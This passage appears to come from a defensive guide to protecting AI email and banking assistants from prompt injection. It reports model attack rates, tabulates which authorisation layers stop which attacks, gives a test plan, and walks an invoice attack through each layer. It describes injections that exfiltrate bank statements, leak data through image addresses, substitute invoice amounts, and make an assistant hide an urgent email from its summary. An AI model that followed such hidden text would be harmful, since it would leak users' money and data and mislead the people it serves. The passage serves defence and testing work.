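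Many assistants run on cheaper models than these. Mellafe Zuvic, who designed ScopeGate, tested 27 models with injections that presented the attacker's action as a step in the user's task. The mean rate of attempted unauthorised calls was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models that a company might choose for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagships. The tools ran in a sandbox and no real data left it, so these rates only measure attempts.

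The averages combine widely varying rates. GPT-4o-mini attempted the call every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and some flagships had high rates. Wording also mattered, with Mistral Large attempting 2.7% of the calls when the injection was crude and 45.9% when it fitted the task. One author wrote all the test cases, which used a single exchange and one way of delivering the attack, so the exact gap between cheap and expensive models is uncertain. Even so, a designer who deploys a smaller model should expect different results from those in the system card of the same company's flagship.

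### Do better models make strict authorisation less necessary?

People who answer yes can point to rapid progress. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and the independent test of Haiku 5.5 suggests that extra attempts gain little against a resistant model. Strict authorisation, meanwhile, leads every day to unfinished tasks, refused calls and approval requests that users stop reading. It also can't prevent a model from writing falsehoods to its user. If an assistant only reads newsletters and drafts replies, its owner might reasonably accept a small injection risk to get fewer interruptions.

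Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make a formal argument for using good models. Permission rules can list the allowed actions, but they cannot determine which of two allowed actions the user wanted. A system that refuses everything is secure but useless, so some part of a useful system has to understand the task.

The opposing view extends Willison's point about filters: a defence with any failure rate loses to repetition. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

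1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. Permission checks do not weaken in this way. Code that refuses every recipient except one will refuse the five-hundredth message as it refused the first.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts are often related. Suppose 1% of situations are always vulnerable and 99% never are. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker limited to one situation has only a 1% chance of succeeding, however often they try.

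Measured results for strong models lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%. The fixed attack broke 4.1% of scenarios on Haiku 5.5 at the first attempt, and only 6.2% after 528 more attempts per scenario.

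However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the calculation predicts, as the results for Qwen show. An attacker can also target many users instead of one. If the average success rate is 1% and they email 500 users of the same assistant, they can expect about five successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, 10,000 emails would yield about 20 successes, assuming that real emails succeed as often as the benchmark's attacks.

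The argument about repetition is therefore too pessimistic for a single user with a strong model, but about right for a product with many users. A better model reduces the number of victims, and authorisation limits what each victim loses. A designer can relax the limits when the worst loss is small, but a low attack success rate is a poor reason to relax them for bank data, particularly since the operator may later change the model.

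OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C tentatively took the same view in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Opus 5's scores came later, but his reasoning still applies to the model, because a lower attack success rate doesn't give it a separate channel for instructions.

### Which layer stops which attack

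Marking, training and classifiers can make every attack in this table rarer but cannot rule any out. The table therefore lists the layers that stop an attack even when the model follows the hidden text.

| What hidden text tries to do | What stops it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Collect login codes the task does not need | Access narrowed to the task | The user's own permissions |
| Send a bank statement to a stranger | A check on the recipient; labels on the data | Narrowed access, if the task needs the statement |
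| Add bank transactions to a permitted reply | Labels; a prewritten reply | A check on the recipient alone |
| Put data in an image address | Blocking outside images; labels applied to the reply | Checks on tool calls |
| Make code contact an outside server | A sandbox with no network | Checks on tool calls, once the code is running |
| Signal data by choosing which page to open | Fetching pages only before reading private data | Labels on the address; a list of permitted pages |
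| Replace a payee's account number | Taking the account from the user's own words | Classifiers, if it looks like ordinary data |
| Delete messages | A token without permission to delete | Limits on outbound connections |
| Mislead the user with a false summary | No layer | All the authorisation layers |
| Cause harm through a permitted recipient | No layer | All the authorisation layers |

An assistant can give a false summary without taking any forbidden action. In one scenario from the arena, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains hidden text. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. A permission check could have stopped the assistant from marking the message as read, but not from leaving it out.

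Besides showing where each statement came from, the interface can show how many messages the assistant searched and use ordinary code to copy important values instead of having a model restate them, but the user still has to look at what it shows.

Permitted recipients cause a similar problem. If someone has taken over the supplier's mailbox, a message to the correct address reaches the attacker. Authorisation can limit the message to one date, but it cannot determine who will read it. A permission that covers more than one recipient can also let data reach an attacker, as when Claude Cowork uploaded data to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own domain.

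### A test plan

The plan below tests the software and the model separately before testing them together. A model's good score against particular attacks does not show that the controls would work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add that an audit of permissions cannot show whether the system correctly records who wrote each document.

1. **Collect ordinary tasks.** Take them from real use and run them without attacks. Include requests that state everything, requests that leave a detail to a document, and requests that leave the action open. Leaving out the vague ones would make both security and usefulness look better than they are.
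2. **Plant attacks in every source.** For each source that outsiders can write to, place hidden text that aims at each sink. Include false data as well as instructions, and aim some attacks at the wording of the answer.
3. **Plant secrets.** Put a different invented account number in the test data for each run, and search the logs for it in encoded and spelled-out forms. To find leaks through the choice of page, run the same task with two different balances and compare the requests.
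4. **Replace the model with a script.** Have the script propose every harmful call directly, so that a resistant model cannot hide a gap in the policy. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with fixed output in this way.
5. **Attack the whole assistant adaptively.** Begin with AgentDojo's fixed text, then use software that rewrites failed attacks, and finally ask people who know the defences to try. Record how many attempts each had.
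6. **Switch off one layer at a time.** Repeat the attacks to see which layer was doing the work.
7. **Repeat the tests after every change** to the model, the policy or the connectors.

Testing with more than one attacking tool helps, because a tool with a high success rate may depend on a few tricks. On Qwen, one of AutoPI's rivals broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broadest setting, but its successes used 21 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue, compared with 31 for AutoPI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with prizes for attacks on complete production agents. Such a competition tests something closer to a deployed assistant than a benchmark of the model alone does.

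The designer can then report these measures side by side:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed leaks | Share of attacked runs in which a planted secret reached a server or mailbox that the tester controls, with the number of attempts allowed |
| Other successful attacks | Share of attacked runs that changed a record or gave the user a false answer |
| Completed tasks | Share of runs with the correct result, counted with and without attacks and with and without the controls |
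| Wrongly refused calls | Share of the calls needed by ordinary tasks that the software refused |
| Prompts per task | Average number of approval requests in an ordinary run |

Confirmed receipt is the main measure because a tool call can fail after the model proposes it, and data can leave without a tool call. As when testing for sinks, the tester should keep watching the server after the chat ends. The tester should also record calls that the software blocked as attempts. If there are many attempts but no leaks, the assistant's safety depends on the policy, so a mistake in the policy would be serious.

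The size of the test limits what a clean result can show. If no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 runs with no successful attack. Even then, the claim covers only attacks like those in the test.

Testers need to report the measures together because a designer can improve any one of them by worsening another. An assistant that asks before every action may show no leaks if the simulated user always refuses the bad request. Testers should also count the leaks that would occur if the user approved everything.

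### The invoice case through every layer

The user asks the assistant to find the supplier's latest invoice, check the bank statement for the payment, and tell the supplier the payment date. The supplier's email contains hidden text meant to make the assistant send the bank statement to an outside address, add ten transactions to the reply, put the user's balance in an image address, and read the invoice amount as £480 instead of £840.

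1. **Permissions.** The user picks the supplier's address and a bank account from lists before the assistant opens any mail. The software stores both choices outside the conversation. The assistant acts under delegated permissions, so the mail provider can tell its requests from the user's.
2. **Narrowed access.** The search tool can reach 26 messages from the supplier, and the statement tool can reach three months of one account. The other 39,974 messages and the rest of the files are out of reach.
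3. **Classifier.** It scans the email and finds nothing, because the hidden text reads like a note from an accounts department. With a cruder attack, the run might stop here.
4. **Marking and training.** A reading model with no tools receives the email, marked as untrusted, and has to return only an amount. A well-trained model would probably return £840. Suppose that this one returns £480.
5. **Lookup.** Ordinary code searches the statement for a payment of £480 to the supplier. If it finds none, the assistant tells the user and sends nothing. If the user once paid the same supplier £480, the code returns the date of that payment.
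6. **Check on each call.** The planning model has not seen the email, so the hidden text should not reach it. If a bug let the text through and the model proposed sending the statement to the outside address, the software would refuse because the user did not pick that recipient.
7. **Labels.** Only the payment date may leave the statement, and only in a prewritten reply to the supplier. The ten transactions have no such exception, so they stay.
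8. **Outbound limits.** The chat window shows plain text and loads no outside images. The assistant has no tool for fetching web pages, so the balance cannot leave in a web address.
9. **Consent.** The user sees no approval request, because the payee's name matches and the rules already cover a date sent to the chosen supplier.

When the amount is correct, the user makes two choices from lists and answers no approval requests, and the supplier receives the right date. If the user had also asked the assistant to answer the supplier's questions, the prewritten reply would not have been enough, and the test would record the task as unfinished.

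Three of the attacker's aims fail even if the model follows the hidden text. The false amount can still work if it matches an old payment. The supplier then receives the date of a payment it already knows about, and the user may believe the £840 invoice is settled. To reduce that risk, the chat can show the amount the assistant read, the matching line from the statement and a link to the original invoice. A user who compares them will see £480 beside an invoice for £840.
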